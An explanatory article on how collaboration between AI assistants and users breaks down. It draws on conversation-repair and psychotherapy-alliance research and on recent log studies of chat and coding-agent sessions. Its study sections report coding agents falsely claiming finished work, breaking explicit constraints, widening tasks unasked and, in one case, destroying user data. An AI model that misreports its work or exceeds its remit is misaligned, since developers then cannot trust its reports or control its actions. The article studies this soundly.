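# Detecting and repairing breakdowns in collaboration between AI assistants and users

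## What a breakdown is and where the ideas for repairing it come from

AI assistants are programs that use a large language model to answer a person's written requests with text or computer code. Some of them, which developers call agents, also edit files, run programs and search the web through many steps with little supervision. A collaboration breakdown is a point at which an assistant and its user no longer share the same goal, method or understanding, so that the work stalls or goes wrong unless somebody corrects the mismatch. Research on such breakdowns is young and borrows much of its vocabulary from two older fields, the study of how people clear up misunderstandings in ordinary talk and psychotherapy research on strains between therapist and client.

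In a hypothetical session, the owner of a web shop asks a coding agent to add pagination, which divides a long list into portions, to the page that shows past orders. After twenty minutes, the agent reports that pagination is in place. It has built infinite scroll, which loads more orders whenever the reader reaches the bottom of the list, but the owner wanted numbered pages with links at the foot. Neither side has been obviously careless. Infinite scroll does fetch the orders in portions, and it didn't occur to the owner that "pagination" needed explaining.

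The breakdown here may involve the goal, the method, a factual assumption or the working relationship. The owner may want the bookkeeper to be able to find an old order again, while the agent has worked toward a page that loads quickly. Or both may want old orders to be findable and disagree only about the method. One side may also have assumed something false. If the agent thought the list held a few hundred orders and it holds 60,000, scrolling is unworkable whatever either of them prefers. Finally, the working relationship may suffer. After a second wrong version, the owner may start checking every changed line, or stop giving the agent anything important, even though the two now agree on everything else.

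It matters which of these has gone wrong, because fixing one can leave another unfixed. Replacing the scroll with page numbers corrects the method but may still not achieve the goal, since a link to page 7 will show different orders once new ones are added at the top.

### Grounding

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) is the usual starting point for explaining how two people avoid such breakdowns. Grounding is its term for the process by which speakers establish that they have understood each other. Perfect understanding is out of reach, so they stop when both believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes".

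Clark and Brennan describe a recorded conversation in which a man they call Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says yes, and only then does she answer no. On their account, Alan has only uttered his question, and does not succeed in asking it until this clarification is over. They therefore divide every contribution to a conversation into two phases: a presentation, in which one person says something, and an acceptance, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. The listener may not have noticed that anyone spoke, may have noticed without catching the words, may have caught the words without grasping what the speaker meant, or may have understood fully.

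If the shop owner's agent had replied "I'll add pagination", it would have shown only that it had caught the word. Repeating someone's words works well for telephone numbers, and callers to British directory enquiries repeated them over 70% of the time. To settle which person or object a speaker means, people more often offer a different description and see whether the speaker accepts it. A reply such as "I'll load more orders as the customer scrolls down" would have revealed the misreading before the agent wrote any code.

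According to Clark and Brennan, people look for positive evidence that they have been understood rather than assuming it from silence. The most common forms are acknowledgments ("uh huh"), continued attention, and a next turn that fits. An assistant gives less of this evidence than a person does. It has no gaze to follow, and a language model can produce a fluent acknowledgment however it has interpreted the request. That leaves the next turn, which comes within a second or so between people. A coding agent's next turn may be the finished job, so the user learns what the agent understood only after it has acted on that understanding.

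How much evidence people need that they have been understood depends on the stakes. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* gives the example of Don, who is expecting Michael at a restaurant. If Don will be at the bar anyway and it hardly matters when Michael arrives, he needs less proof that Michael has understood the arrangement. By the same reasoning, an agent can guess at the layout of a throwaway prototype but should not guess which customer records to delete.

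The effort that grounding takes depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan list eleven costs of grounding, including those of producing an utterance, switching speakers and repairing a fault. Several of these are higher when people type. When messages are not received as they are produced, as in email, it is very hard for the other person to repair a fault, and faults tend to compound in the meantime. A chat with an assistant leaves a written record to go back to, but working with an agent that runs alone for a long stretch is more like exchanging email than talking face to face.

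The shop owner's brief request is not lazy. Clark and Brennan argue that people try to minimise their combined effort, and that saying something imperfect and letting the listener help often takes less of it than composing a flawless instruction. This works only if the listener helps. Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, interviewed 16 designers, developers and other practitioners who work on systems that use language models, and concluded that in much of this work the user carries most of the burden of repair. They call this pattern weak collaboration, in which the exchange goes back and forth like a partnership but the human alone works out what went wrong and steers the system back. Sixteen accounts from large technology companies cannot show how common the pattern is, but the practitioners' descriptions closely fit the shop owner's position.

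### Conversational repair

Grounding explains why speakers check on each other. *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) describes what they do when a check fails, based on a large collection of taped conversations. The paper uses the word "repair" rather than "correction" because much of what it describes involves no error, such as a speaker searching for a name. Its main distinction is between the person who starts a repair and the person who completes it. This gives four combinations, all of which occur in the recordings and could occur in the shop owner's session.

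| Who starts it | Who completes it | In recorded talk | In the pagination session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Speaker | "this year" becomes "I mean this quarter" | The owner adds "with numbered pages" straight after the request |
| Listener | Speaker | Dan says that Al is here; Roger asks "He is?"; Dan says "Well he was" | The agent asks which kind of pagination; the owner names it |
| Speaker | Listener | A speaker cannot recall Mr Watts's first name; the listener supplies it | The owner gropes for the term for page links; the agent supplies it |
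| Listener | Listener | One person says "playing around"; the other says "fooling around" | The agent replaces the owner's word with its own |

Speakers correct themselves far more often than others correct them. Schegloff and his co-authors call this a preference, meaning a feature of how conversation is organised rather than something people want. The speaker gets the first chances to make a repair, during the turn that contains the problem and just after it. Listeners rarely interrupt to start a repair, and they often wait slightly longer than they need to before speaking, which gives the speaker another chance. When they do step in, they typically point out the problem and let the speaker fix it, even when they plainly know the answer. In one example, a man says that somebody likes "that waider over there", his friend asks "Wait-er?", and he replies "Waitress, sorry".

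Clark and Brennan attribute the preference for self-repair to effort, since a correction from the listener takes extra turns and the speaker still has to accept it. With an AI assistant there is a stronger reason to leave the fix to the user, because only the user knows what they meant. But the assistant has to do more of the work of spotting trouble than a human listener would. A listener can use the hesitations and restarts in speech, whereas chat users do most of their self-repair before pressing "send", so the assistant sees only the clean result.

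Listeners do sometimes correct speakers outright, though usually in a softened form such as "You mean narrow?". Schegloff and his co-authors noticed, on limited data, that parents seem to be an exception and correct young children fairly freely.

*Repair after Next Turn* (Schegloff, 1992) describes how speakers correct a misunderstanding that comes to light only in the listener's reply. In one example, a press officer at a civil defence headquarters asks the chief engineer during a hurricane which ones are closed and which are open. He answers "most of 'em" and begins pointing them out, and she tells him she means the roads, not the shelters. Schegloff calls this third-position repair because the question comes first, the mistaken answer second, and the correction third. He regards it as the last systematic opportunity in conversation to catch a misunderstanding.

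"I meant numbered pages" is a repair of this kind, and users of coding agents make such repairs after the work is finished. The engineer lost only a few seconds, but here the agent has already changed the shop's code. Users may also be less likely to speak up than the press officer was. In *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, Abbaschian (2026) cites research in which people started fewer repairs when they knew they were addressing an artificial agent, compared with a rate of roughly one every 1.4 minutes between people.

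### The working alliance and its ruptures

Studies of talk deal with single misunderstandings, so they are of little use when a user understands the assistant perfectly well but has stopped trusting it. For that problem, researchers can turn to psychotherapy. In *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance*, Bordin (1979) proposed that the success of any school of therapy depends in large part on how strongly therapist and patient collaborate. This working alliance has three features: agreement on goals, an assignment of tasks, and the development of a bond.

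A patient can disagree with the therapist about the goals of therapy or only about its tasks. A patient who believes that their problems come entirely from outside circumstances will not accept the goal of changing their own habits of thought. Another may share that goal but see no point in keeping a daily tally of assertive acts. Bordin was convinced that a task helps only to the extent that the therapist can link it vividly to the patient's own sense of what is wrong.

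A rupture is a strain or deterioration in the alliance, though Muran (2022), who helped to develop the concept, concedes that there is "too much confusion" about its meaning. Zilcha-Mano and Muran (2024), in *Thinking Transtheoretically About Alliance and Rupture*, give two definitions. The first follows Bordin and covers disagreement about tasks or goals and any decline in trust or respect. The second describes a failure in the unspoken negotiation between two people's needs for independence and for closeness. Therapists recognise ruptures when a patient moves away from them, for example by shutting down, or moves against them, for example by complaining. *Effects of deliberate practice and structured feedback in psychotherapy training (DeeP)*, a trial protocol, describes ruptures as ranging from minor tension to the collapse of the relationship, so a rupture need not amount to a breakdown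 in the sense used for assistants.

Bordin thought the alliance would apply to teachers and students, to community groups and their leaders and, with a slight extension, to parents and children, but he did not consider machines. Two of its three features, goals and tasks, extend to AI agents with little argument. The owner has a goal, the agent works toward some goal, and an observer can ask whether they match. The tasks are just as easy to identify: who writes the code, who tests it, and what the agent may change without asking.

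Whether the bond applies to an AI agent is open to dispute. Later writers describe it as mutual trust and respect, and it is hard to say what an agent's respect would consist of, or what would remain of it if the agent keeps no memory of earlier sessions. But Bordin did not require the same bond in every relationship. He contrasted a therapist who hands over a form for recording daily behaviour with one who shares personal feelings, and held that the two bonds differ in kind without one necessarily being stronger. A relationship like the first might need little more than the user's justified confidence that the assistant does what it reports. This bond is one-sided, but it can be observed in how much the user delegates and how much the user checks.

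The dispute may matter less than it appears. *Examining the Roles of Goal, Task, and Bond in Therapeutic Alliance Ruptures*, an analysis of 221 client records from a training clinic, reports that disagreement over goals and disagreement over tasks were each more likely to lead to a rupture than a weakening of the bond. Records from one clinic are weak evidence for a general rule. But if most ruptures start with goals and tasks even in therapy, the features that transfer most easily to assistants are also the ones most worth watching.

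A larger difference is the purpose of repair. In some therapies, working through a rupture is part of the treatment, because the patient learns something about dealing with other people. The shop owner has no such need and wants the order list fixed. The closest approach in therapy is the one Zilcha-Mano and Muran recommend for patients who already get on well with others. They expect these patients to have few ruptures and a simple explanation of the misunderstanding to be enough.

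### Friction and breakdown

Friction includes the many things that slow a session down when nothing has gone wrong between the two parties, and some of it is useful. Suppose the agent runs the shop's tests for nine minutes before it reports back. The owner has to wait, but both know what is happening and why. Or suppose the owner asks for numbered pages and the agent objects that jumping to page 900 will be slow with this database. If the owner weighs the objection and still decides on numbered pages, the disagreement has left them better coordinated than before.

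Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) draw a similar line in *ProACT*. Their agent follows discussions among several people and decides when to step in. They define disagreement, uncertainty or delay as a breakdown when it blocks the collaboration, for instance by obscuring what someone intends, hiding a trade-off or violating a constraint. In the page 900 example, the agent's objection would become a breakdown if the agent kept it to itself and quietly limited the list to the latest hundred pages. Their list of breakdowns also includes forgotten constraints, drifting goals and circular discussions, all of which can occur with a single user. It also includes unequal participation among group members, which has no obvious equivalent when only one person is talking to the assistant.

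Abbaschian counts a difference between intended and understood meaning as a misunderstanding only above a threshold of materiality, which depends on how the difference affects what people then do. If the owner pictured blue page links and the agent made them grey, that would not be a misunderstanding for most shops, but it would be for a shop with strict rules about its brand. This threshold is close to Clark and Brennan's "current purposes", and under either idea, nobody can judge a breakdown from the wording alone.

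A calm conversation doesn't prove that the collaboration is working, either. The owner might thank the agent, close the window and discover the infinite scroll a week later when the bookkeeper complains. In that case, the breakdown began with the agent's first reply, before there was any friction.

### What an assistant has to get through

To fix the pagination problem, an agent first has to notice it, either in the request, where a common word has two meanings, or later in the owner's reaction. Then it must decide whether to speak. Asking about every ambiguous word would tire the owner, so Yang and colleagues give their agent two possible actions at every turn, one of which is to stay silent. If the agent does speak, it has to ask a question that pinpoints the problem and that the owner can answer immediately, such as whether customers should see numbered pages or a list that grows as they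 scroll.

The repair may involve more than writing the next piece of code. The agent has to remove the scrolling it built, and perhaps tell the owner which other pages it changed. The owner may then correct the repair, and the agent has to understand what the correction is about. If the owner complains that links to page 7 keep changing, the complaint concerns the goal, and restyling the page numbers will not resolve it. The agent then has to check that the correction held. An "ok" from the owner is weak evidence. It is stronger evidence if the bookkeeper finds the old order, and stronger still if the owner asks a week later for the same treatment of the customer list and gets numbered pages without having to specify them.

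## How often collaboration breaks down in real use

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 16,118 breakdowns in 20,574 real coding sessions. One closely resembles the shop owner's pagination mix-up. A developer building a page of trending memes asked a coding agent "could we paginate?", and the agent added infinite scroll. When the developer asked "how do i navigate to the next page!?", the agent answered that there was no need to, because the page already had infinite scroll.

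Two other large studies count trouble in logs of real use. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found friction in about half of chat conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that users pushed back against a coding agent or interrupted it in about half of their turns. The similarity between the figures is a coincidence, since one is a share of conversations and the other is a share of turns, which are very different amounts of trouble.

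### Friction in chat conversations

Shao's team at Stanford University analysed a random sample of 249,834 conversations from the Claude.ai website in late April and early May 2026. The sample covers free and paying consumers but excludes Anthropic's agent products, such as Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the company collected the data for the researchers, who analysed it independently. A language model answered a fixed list of questions about each conversation, Anthropic's software grouped the answers into clusters, and the team received the size and a description of each cluster. To protect privacy, the researchers never saw the conversations themselves.

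One question was whether the conversation contained any friction, breakdown, difficulty or misalignment, including misunderstandings, wrong answers, unmet expectations and failed attempts. The model answered yes for 49.7% of conversations. The share with a visible breakdown must be lower, because a link that the assistant cannot open counts as friction even if the two sides understand each other.

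Shao and colleagues attributed 19.4% of the friction to the user alone, nearly always because the request left something out. They attributed 38.6% to the model alone, mostly because it could not do the task (28.5%) and less often because it invented facts (8.3%). In the remaining 42.0%, the user left something out and the model then misread the request.

Collaboration can break down quickly. In one conversation from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that the team used to develop its questions, a user asked for a comic video script in which "NK" answers the web's most asked questions. The assistant wrote a script about North Korea. The user replied, "NK as in Night King", meaning a character from *Game of Thrones*, and the assistant wrote a new script. The user's correction is a third-position repair of the kind Schegloff described.

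The team labeled the friction in the Night King conversation productive, meaning that it led to clarification, refinement or learning. About a third of topics (33.0%) had both frequent friction and a high share of productive outcomes. These topics, which include software debugging and brand design, accounted for 40.8% of the consequential or high-stakes tasks. In *Humans and AI Engage in Meaningful Collaborations*, a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Zhao concludes that "friction can be beneficial".

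The data supports a weaker claim, that people often make progress despite friction. The user eventually got the right script, but would have got it sooner if the assistant had asked what NK stood for. Showing that the friction itself helped would have required comparing these conversations with similar ones that ran smoothly. High-stakes conversations are also nearly twice as long as trivial ones (12.4 turns against 6.5), so there are more chances for friction to occur and more time for the user to get past it.

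#### How users try to recover

Users took steps to deal with the friction in 78.7% of the conversations where it occurred. The most common step, taken in 49.7% of all conversations with friction, was a direct repair, such as correcting the answer or pasting in a missing file. Of these attempts, 61.8% ended productively, compared with 67.1% of attempts to find out where the misunderstanding lay, for example by asking the assistant a clarifying question.

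Conversations ended productively even more often when users tried some narrower tactics. The rate was 81.5% when they challenged the model's reasoning, 80.3% when they asked for something simpler, and 76.8% when they corrected a factual error. Rewording or repeating the request, which users did in 22.3% of cases, was less reliable. Conversations ended unproductively 19.8% of the time when users changed only the language of the request, and 40.4% of the time when they reformulated it after an image was removed.

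Users choose a tactic to suit the problem, and some problems are easier to fix than others, so these results don't establish that users should argue more and rephrase less. A model can often correct a reasoning error once someone points it out, but no wording will restore a missing image. The same language model also judged both the user's tactic and its outcome, so it could have mistaken an assistant's quick concession for progress. At least one example suggests that it can distinguish the two. When a user doubted the assistant's guess about which synthesiser appears on a Roy Ayers record, the assistant replied that the user might be right but offered no evidence, and the model labelled the friction unproductive.

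Restarts are almost certainly more common than the study's 0.8%, which covers only users who started again within the same thread. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of how people give feedback to conversational agents, several of the 16 participants described restarting the conversation or trying a different model when their repairs failed. Either would appear in a log only as the end of the original conversation.

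#### How far to trust the labels

The study's main weakness is that the team could check few of the model's labels. For each question, the researchers labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with the model's. The labels matched 56% of the time at first. The team then rewrote the instructions until the labels matched on all ten conversations, which shows little more than that the instructions fit those ten. Even on ten new conversations, a perfect score would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 70%. A later run on 10,000 conversations tested whether the labels spread across the available categories, not whether they were correct.

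With nearly 250,000 conversations, sampling error could shift the 49.7% by only about 0.2 percentage points. Labeling errors could shift it much further, in an unknown direction. Anthropic is releasing the aggregate data, which lets outsiders recheck the sums but not the labels. It is safe to say that friction is common, but the exact split of fault between user and model is less certain, because the labeling model has to assign fault as well as detect that something went wrong.

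### Breakdowns in coding sessions

Tang and colleagues worked with full transcripts. Developers had saved 14,789 of the sessions with SpecStory, a tool that records chats with coding agents, and published them on GitHub. The other 5,785 came from the first release of SWE-chat. Developers used the agents in a code editor in some sessions and from a command line in others.

The team counted a breakdown, which it calls misalignment, only if the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. The language model GPT-5.4 listed candidate episodes from each session, with supporting quotations. A second pass by the same model then rejected 46% of the 29,896 candidates. In many of these, the first pass had flagged something that had not bothered the developer. Others depended on events missing from the log, such as unrecorded edits. Two experts checked 200 of the surviving episodes and judged 93% to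 be genuine. This is a much stronger test than checking ten conversations per question.

The episodes fall into seven forms. The shares add up to more than 100% because about 30% of episodes have more than one label.

| Form of breakdown | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit constraint | 38.33% | The agent expands a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misreading what the developer wants | 26.95% | The agent builds infinite scroll when the developer expects pages |
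| Misreporting its own work | 22.58% | The agent reports ten out of ten tasks complete, and the feature then fails on a missing database column |
| Writing faulty code | 17.82% | The agent adds a test that expects the year 1961 where the program correctly returns 1936 |
| Misdiagnosing the project | 11.56% | The agent blames outdated settings for errors that are in the code |
| Going beyond the request | 10.20% | The developer asks why a slide is in landscape format, and the agent changes the format |
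| Running a command incorrectly | 2.87% | The agent joins two commands in a way that the developer's system rejects |

The ranking partly reflects which problems developers mention. A developer who has told an agent three times not to ask for confirmation will probably complain the fourth time, but may fix a small bug in the editor without mentioning it, so the bug never enters the data. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which means faulty code is probably more common than the table suggests.

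#### Causes

The most common cause, at 36.49% of episodes, is that the agent failed to follow an instruction it had clearly received. This explains almost nothing, because it only restates that the agent broke a rule, and the researchers used the category when no more specific cause fitted. In another 26.85% of episodes, they could not determine the cause from the log.

Among the remaining causes, an underspecified instruction contributed to 15.36% of all episodes and to 44.10% of those in which the agent misread what the developer wanted, including the meme page. In 11.11% of episodes, the agent acted before it had looked at enough of the project. This was the leading cause of wrong diagnoses, in which the agent acted on a plausible explanation as if it had confirmed it. The agent widened the task without being asked in 9.47% of episodes and lost track of something from earlier in the session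 in 4.30%. The least common cause, at 2.44%, was a default, such as a standard "best practice", overriding an explicit preference.

Even people find it hard to assign causes to breakdowns. The two human annotators agreed on the causes in 65% of 100 sampled episodes, and the model matched their final labels in 72%.

#### Costs and repairs

In 90.50% of episodes, the breakdown wasted the developer's effort and reduced their trust but did not damage the software. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these, an agent that was supposed to help set up passwordless login changed the system that stored user accounts, and the developer reported that this had destroyed existing users' data.

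The model was least accurate when labeling severity, at 64%, so its distinction between wasted effort and minor damage is imprecise. The finding that severe damage is rare is more reliable, because severe cases stayed below 2% when the team repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. But the figures describe agents under supervision, and developers may have caught many errors before they spread. In command-line sessions, where developers tend to delegate broader tasks, 7.82% of damaging episodes affected systems outside the project, compared with 1.60% in code editors.

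Only 9.33% of the episodes, 1,504 in all, reached a visible resolution. Others may have been resolved without the developer saying so, because developers report failures more readily than successes and usually move on to the next request once a problem has gone away.

Of the 1,504 visibly resolved episodes, 91.49% required explicit correction from the developer. The developer took over the work in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%, about 45 episodes. The study counted only breakdowns that had already reached the developer, where we would expect most repairs to follow a complaint, so these figures don't show how often agents catch their own mistakes. If the agent on the meme page had reread the request, removed the scrolling and added page links before replying, the developer would have had nothing to complain about and there would have been no episode to count.

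#### Changes over time

Breakdowns became less frequent per user turn between February 2025 and April 2026. The share involving faulty code or wrong diagnoses shrank, while the share involving broken constraints or false reports grew. Because breakdowns became less frequent overall, this doesn't necessarily mean that agents broke constraints more often. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward passing tests more than following a developer's stated constraints, which is harder to measure. The logs can't be used to test this explanation, and the agents, tasks and mix of developers all changed over the same period.

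Breakdowns also tended to recur within a project. A session had a breakdown 51.9% of the time if the previous session in the same repository had one, and 33.6% of the time if it did not. Some projects are harder than others, so this does not show that one breakdown causes the next.

### Frequent pushback and successful sessions

SWE-chat is a growing collection of sessions contributed by developers who install Entire.io, a tool that records their work with coding agents and links each session to the code they save. By September 2026, it held almost 18,000 sessions and more than 229,000 user prompts from over 700 repositories.

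In sessions with Claude Code, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%, for a total of 50.2%. Baumann and colleagues divide pushback into corrections, such as pointing out that the agent has overlooked a field in the data; rejections, such as telling it to undo a change; and failure reports, such as saying that a supposedly fixed feature is still broken. These rates hardly changed between January and September 2026 and were similar whether the agent wrote all or only part of the code.

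Another language model scored every session from 0 to 100 for success and gave 87.5% of them at least 50. Two people scored a sample of 100 sessions, and 88 of those sessions got at least 50.

These results are compatible because one describes turns and the other whole sessions. Suppose the shop owner asks for pagination, replies that the pages should have numbers, reports that page 7 is blank, and finally says that everything works and asks for the same on the customer list. Two of the four messages are pushback, but the owner now has a working order list. This session would be scored favorably because the scoring model is instructed to weigh the ending heavily. Repeated corrections count against the agent, but a clean finish can outweigh them.

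The threshold of 50 is also lenient. Under the instructions, a session that scores between 50 and 69 made meaningful progress but left a significant part unfinished or has a known defect. Only sessions that score 70 or more meet the core goal. The average score of 73.2 is therefore more informative than the 87.5%, and it suggests that a typical session achieves its main purpose but leaves some details unfinished.

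Some pushback is also an ordinary part of working together. Under the classifier's instructions, "on second thought, skip the tests" counts as a correction, even though the agent has done nothing wrong and the user has changed their mind. In Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks's terms for conversation, this is closer to a speaker's self-repair than to a correction of the listener. The most common type of user in SWE-chat, labelled the "expert nitpicker", has a stable goal and keeps adjusting how the agent carries it out. Pushback was especially frequent in work on user interfaces, at 74%, probably because people find it easier to say what is wrong with a screen they can see than to describe the right one beforehand.

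Users can also interrupt at a useful moment. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to finish planning and get ready to start, a step that makes up only 0.1% of all its actions. Users who stop an agent there have read the plan, disagreed with it and prevented the mistake before the agent changed any code, an opportunity the meme developer didn't have.

Still, the success scores probably overstate how well the agents do. Entire.io publishes a session only when the developer saves code from it, so sessions whose results were thrown away entirely may be missing from the data. If such sessions made up 10% of the total and each scored zero, the average would fall from 73.2 to 65.9. At 30%, it would fall to 51.2. Even in the published sessions, developers saved only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote.

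The model that labelled the prompts matched the human labels on 79 out of 100 when it only had to tell pushback from everything else. If all its mistakes ran in one direction, the true pushback rate could be about 20 points higher or lower. The contributors are also early adopters who work in public, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository.

### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

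| Setting | What counts | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat on Claude.ai | Anything that slows the user's progress | Conversation | 49.7% |
| Coding agents in code editors | A breakdown that the developer's pushback reveals | User turn | 0.132 episodes |
| Coding agents on the command line | The same | User turn | 0.051 episodes |
| Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat | A correction, rejection, failure report or interruption | User turn | 50.2% |

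A conversation counts once no matter how many times it goes wrong, so longer conversations are more likely to be counted. If each of seven exchanges had an independent 10% chance of friction, 52% of conversations would contain some. Although the figures for Claude.ai and Claude Code are similar, friction could therefore be much less frequent per exchange on Claude.ai.

The contrast between the two studies of coding agents is sharper because most of the command-line sessions that Tang and colleagues studied came from SWE-chat, the dataset that Baumann and colleagues used. Tang and colleagues found about one breakdown per 20 user turns, while Baumann and colleagues labelled nearly half of all turns as pushback. Different definitions explain much of the gap. Five complaints about the same bug count as five instances of pushback but can be a single breakdown episode, and a change of mind counts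 only as pushback. Tang and colleagues also discarded every episode that they could not support with evidence from the log, whereas the SWE-chat classifier was instructed to lean towards pushback in doubtful cases that contained words such as "wrong" or "broken".

The pushback rate is the better guide to how much users steer, while the episode rate is closer to how often a developer and an agent are visibly at cross purposes. Neither includes failures that users never mention. The chat study could in principle include some of these, since its classifier did not require a complaint, but only if the trouble showed in the text.

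### Causes that recur

Missing information is a leading cause of breakdowns in the chat study and a smaller one in coding. It contributed to about 61% of the friction on Claude.ai, counting both the cases where the user's omission was the only cause and those where the model compounded it. Tang and colleagues attribute only 15.36% of breakdowns to an underspecified instruction. The difference is probably due in part to how people work. On Claude.ai, 41% of users' requests asked for the whole result at once, and most were vague about the details. Developers often give an agent standing rules, which leave less unstated but give the agent more instructions to violate. The method also matters, since Tang and colleagues assigned a single cause to 94% of their episodes and so rarely recorded more than one.

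In both settings, the omission causes problems when the assistant chooses a plausible reading and continues. With NK and the meme page, the assistant completed the request on its own, and the user learned how only from the result. Coding agents seldom stop to ask, so users often have to clarify in their next message what the agent could have asked about earlier.

Agents also break clear instructions, and the logs and interviews seem to differ on how often lost context is the cause. In *Feedback by Design*, 10 of the 16 participants complained that the assistant lost the context and drifted from the original goal. Tang and colleagues attribute only 4.30% of breakdowns to lost context, but their largest category, the failure to follow a clearly received instruction, may contain many more such cases. In a transcript, an agent that has lost track of a rule looks much like one that still has the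 rule available and breaks it anyway.

False reports of success appear in both coding studies. They make up 22.58% of the breakdowns in Tang and colleagues' data, and Baumann and colleagues illustrate their failure reports with an agent that announces a fix while the user's screenshot shows the feature still broken. Baumann and colleagues also cite an analysis by the research group Transluce, which found that agents oversold their success in only 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. The first percentage is a share of breakdowns and the second is a share of sessions, so they aren't directly comparable. Tang and colleagues' category is also broad, and includes any premature claim that the developer's next message disproved. A developer who has caught even one false report has reason to test everything the agent later describes as finished.

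## Why an early misreading persists

When the developer of the meme page complained, the coding agent replied that page links were unnecessary because the page already had infinite scroll, a feature the agent had added through its own misreading.

A language model writes each reply from the transcript so far, including its own earlier replies. If a request leaves something out, the model usually guesses the likely meaning and gives a complete answer. The transcript shows who wrote each message but not which parts of the assistant's messages were guesses, so the next reply can build on a guess as if the user had asked for it.

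### An instruction revealed piece by piece

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) took tasks that models usually do well and revealed the instructions gradually. One task is a school arithmetic problem in which Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he will take to have 60.

The researchers split this problem into five short messages, which they call shards. The first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The other four, which can come in any order, give his opponent (his sister), how fast he makes snowballs, how many he wants and how fast they melt. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour but 8 melt, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours to reach 60. A model that answers before it receives the message about melting will probably give three hours.

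Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It has the whole instruction and reveals at most one shard per turn, choosing whichever best fits the conversation. If the assistant asks how many snowballs Jay wants, the user tells it. The assistant gets no warning that the first message is incomplete. Software scores every answer the assistant gives, and the conversation ends when an answer is right or the shards run out. The assistant gets credit for its best attempt, which gives it an advantage over the single-message version, where it sees the whole instruction at once but can answer only once.

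The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, writing calls to other software, solving arithmetic problems, captioning tables, and summarising about twenty documents. Fifteen models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted around 100 instructions per task, ten times in each condition. In one control condition, the models received all the shards at once as a bulleted list, to test whether splitting and rewording the instructions had lost any information.

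The models kept 95% of their original-instruction score when given the bulleted list, and 61% when given one shard per turn. Later papers cite the second result as a 39% drop, which is relative to the original score rather than in percentage points. GPT-4.1 fell from 96.6 to 72.6 on Python functions and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did much worse on 31 instructions even when each was split across only two messages, although these instructions were more complex than average. But length alone doesn't cause the drop. Neither model did worse at translating a German document when the user revealed it two sentences at a time, because a new sentence leaves the earlier translation intact, whereas learning that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer.

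### Good runs and bad runs

A model's average score can fall because its best work gets worse or because its work becomes erratic. Laban and colleagues distinguish these causes using percentiles of the ten scores for each instruction. Aptitude is the 90th percentile, roughly what the model achieves on a good run. Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, the gap between a good run and a bad one. The scores in this table are invented and all belong to one instruction.

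| Case | Ten scores, from worst to best | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction | 80, 80, 80, 85, 85, 85, 85, 90, 90, 90 | 85 | 90 | 10 |
| Shards, erratic model | 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 90 | 55 | 90 | 70 |
| Shards, weaker model | 50, 50, 50, 55, 55, 55, 55, 60, 60, 60 | 55 | 60 | 10 |

The average falls by 30 points in both cases. The erratic model can still score 90 but often scores far lower, while the weaker model gives about the same mediocre answer every time.

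The real models behaved more like the erratic one. On average, their aptitude fell by 16% and their unreliability rose by 112%. When given the whole instruction at once, GPT-4.1 scored 68 on a bad run and 82 on a good one. When given one shard per turn, it scored 24 on a bad run and 71 on a good one.

The scoring exaggerates this contrast because four of the six tasks are pass or fail. If a model solves a problem on all ten runs and later on only six, its 90th percentile score stays at 100 while its 10th percentile score drops from 100 to 0, so the entire loss counts as unreliability. Still, aptitude would have fallen much further if the models had become unable to solve most of the problems. A second attempt therefore has a fair chance of succeeding after a failed first one.

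### How the guess survives

In the Python and arithmetic tasks, models sometimes asked a question or discussed the problem before answering. Conversations scored 30.9 on average when the first full answer came in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Part of this gap may be an artefact, because a conversation stops as soon as an answer is right, so a successful first attempt tends to count as a late one.

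The answers also kept traces of earlier guesses. They grew longer with each attempt, and the last ones were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the whole instruction given at once. Even the correct Python programs were 27% longer, which suggests that the models had patched their old code instead of starting again. An agent would be doing the same if it added page numbers to the shop's order list but left the scrolling code in place.

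Another condition gives stronger evidence. After the last shard, the user told the assistant that its earlier answers were wrong and restated everything in a single list. GPT-4o then averaged 76.6 on four tasks, compared with 90.9 when it received such a list at the start of a fresh conversation. The main difference was the earlier conversation, which apparently lowered its average by about 14 points.

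Other researchers have edited the transcript itself. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for code to cluster data with a method called UMAP and later asked for t-SNE instead. The model could see its earlier code and copied a UMAP distance setting into the t-SNE code, which introduced a bug. It wrote correct code without that earlier reply. Across real chat logs, replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full text.

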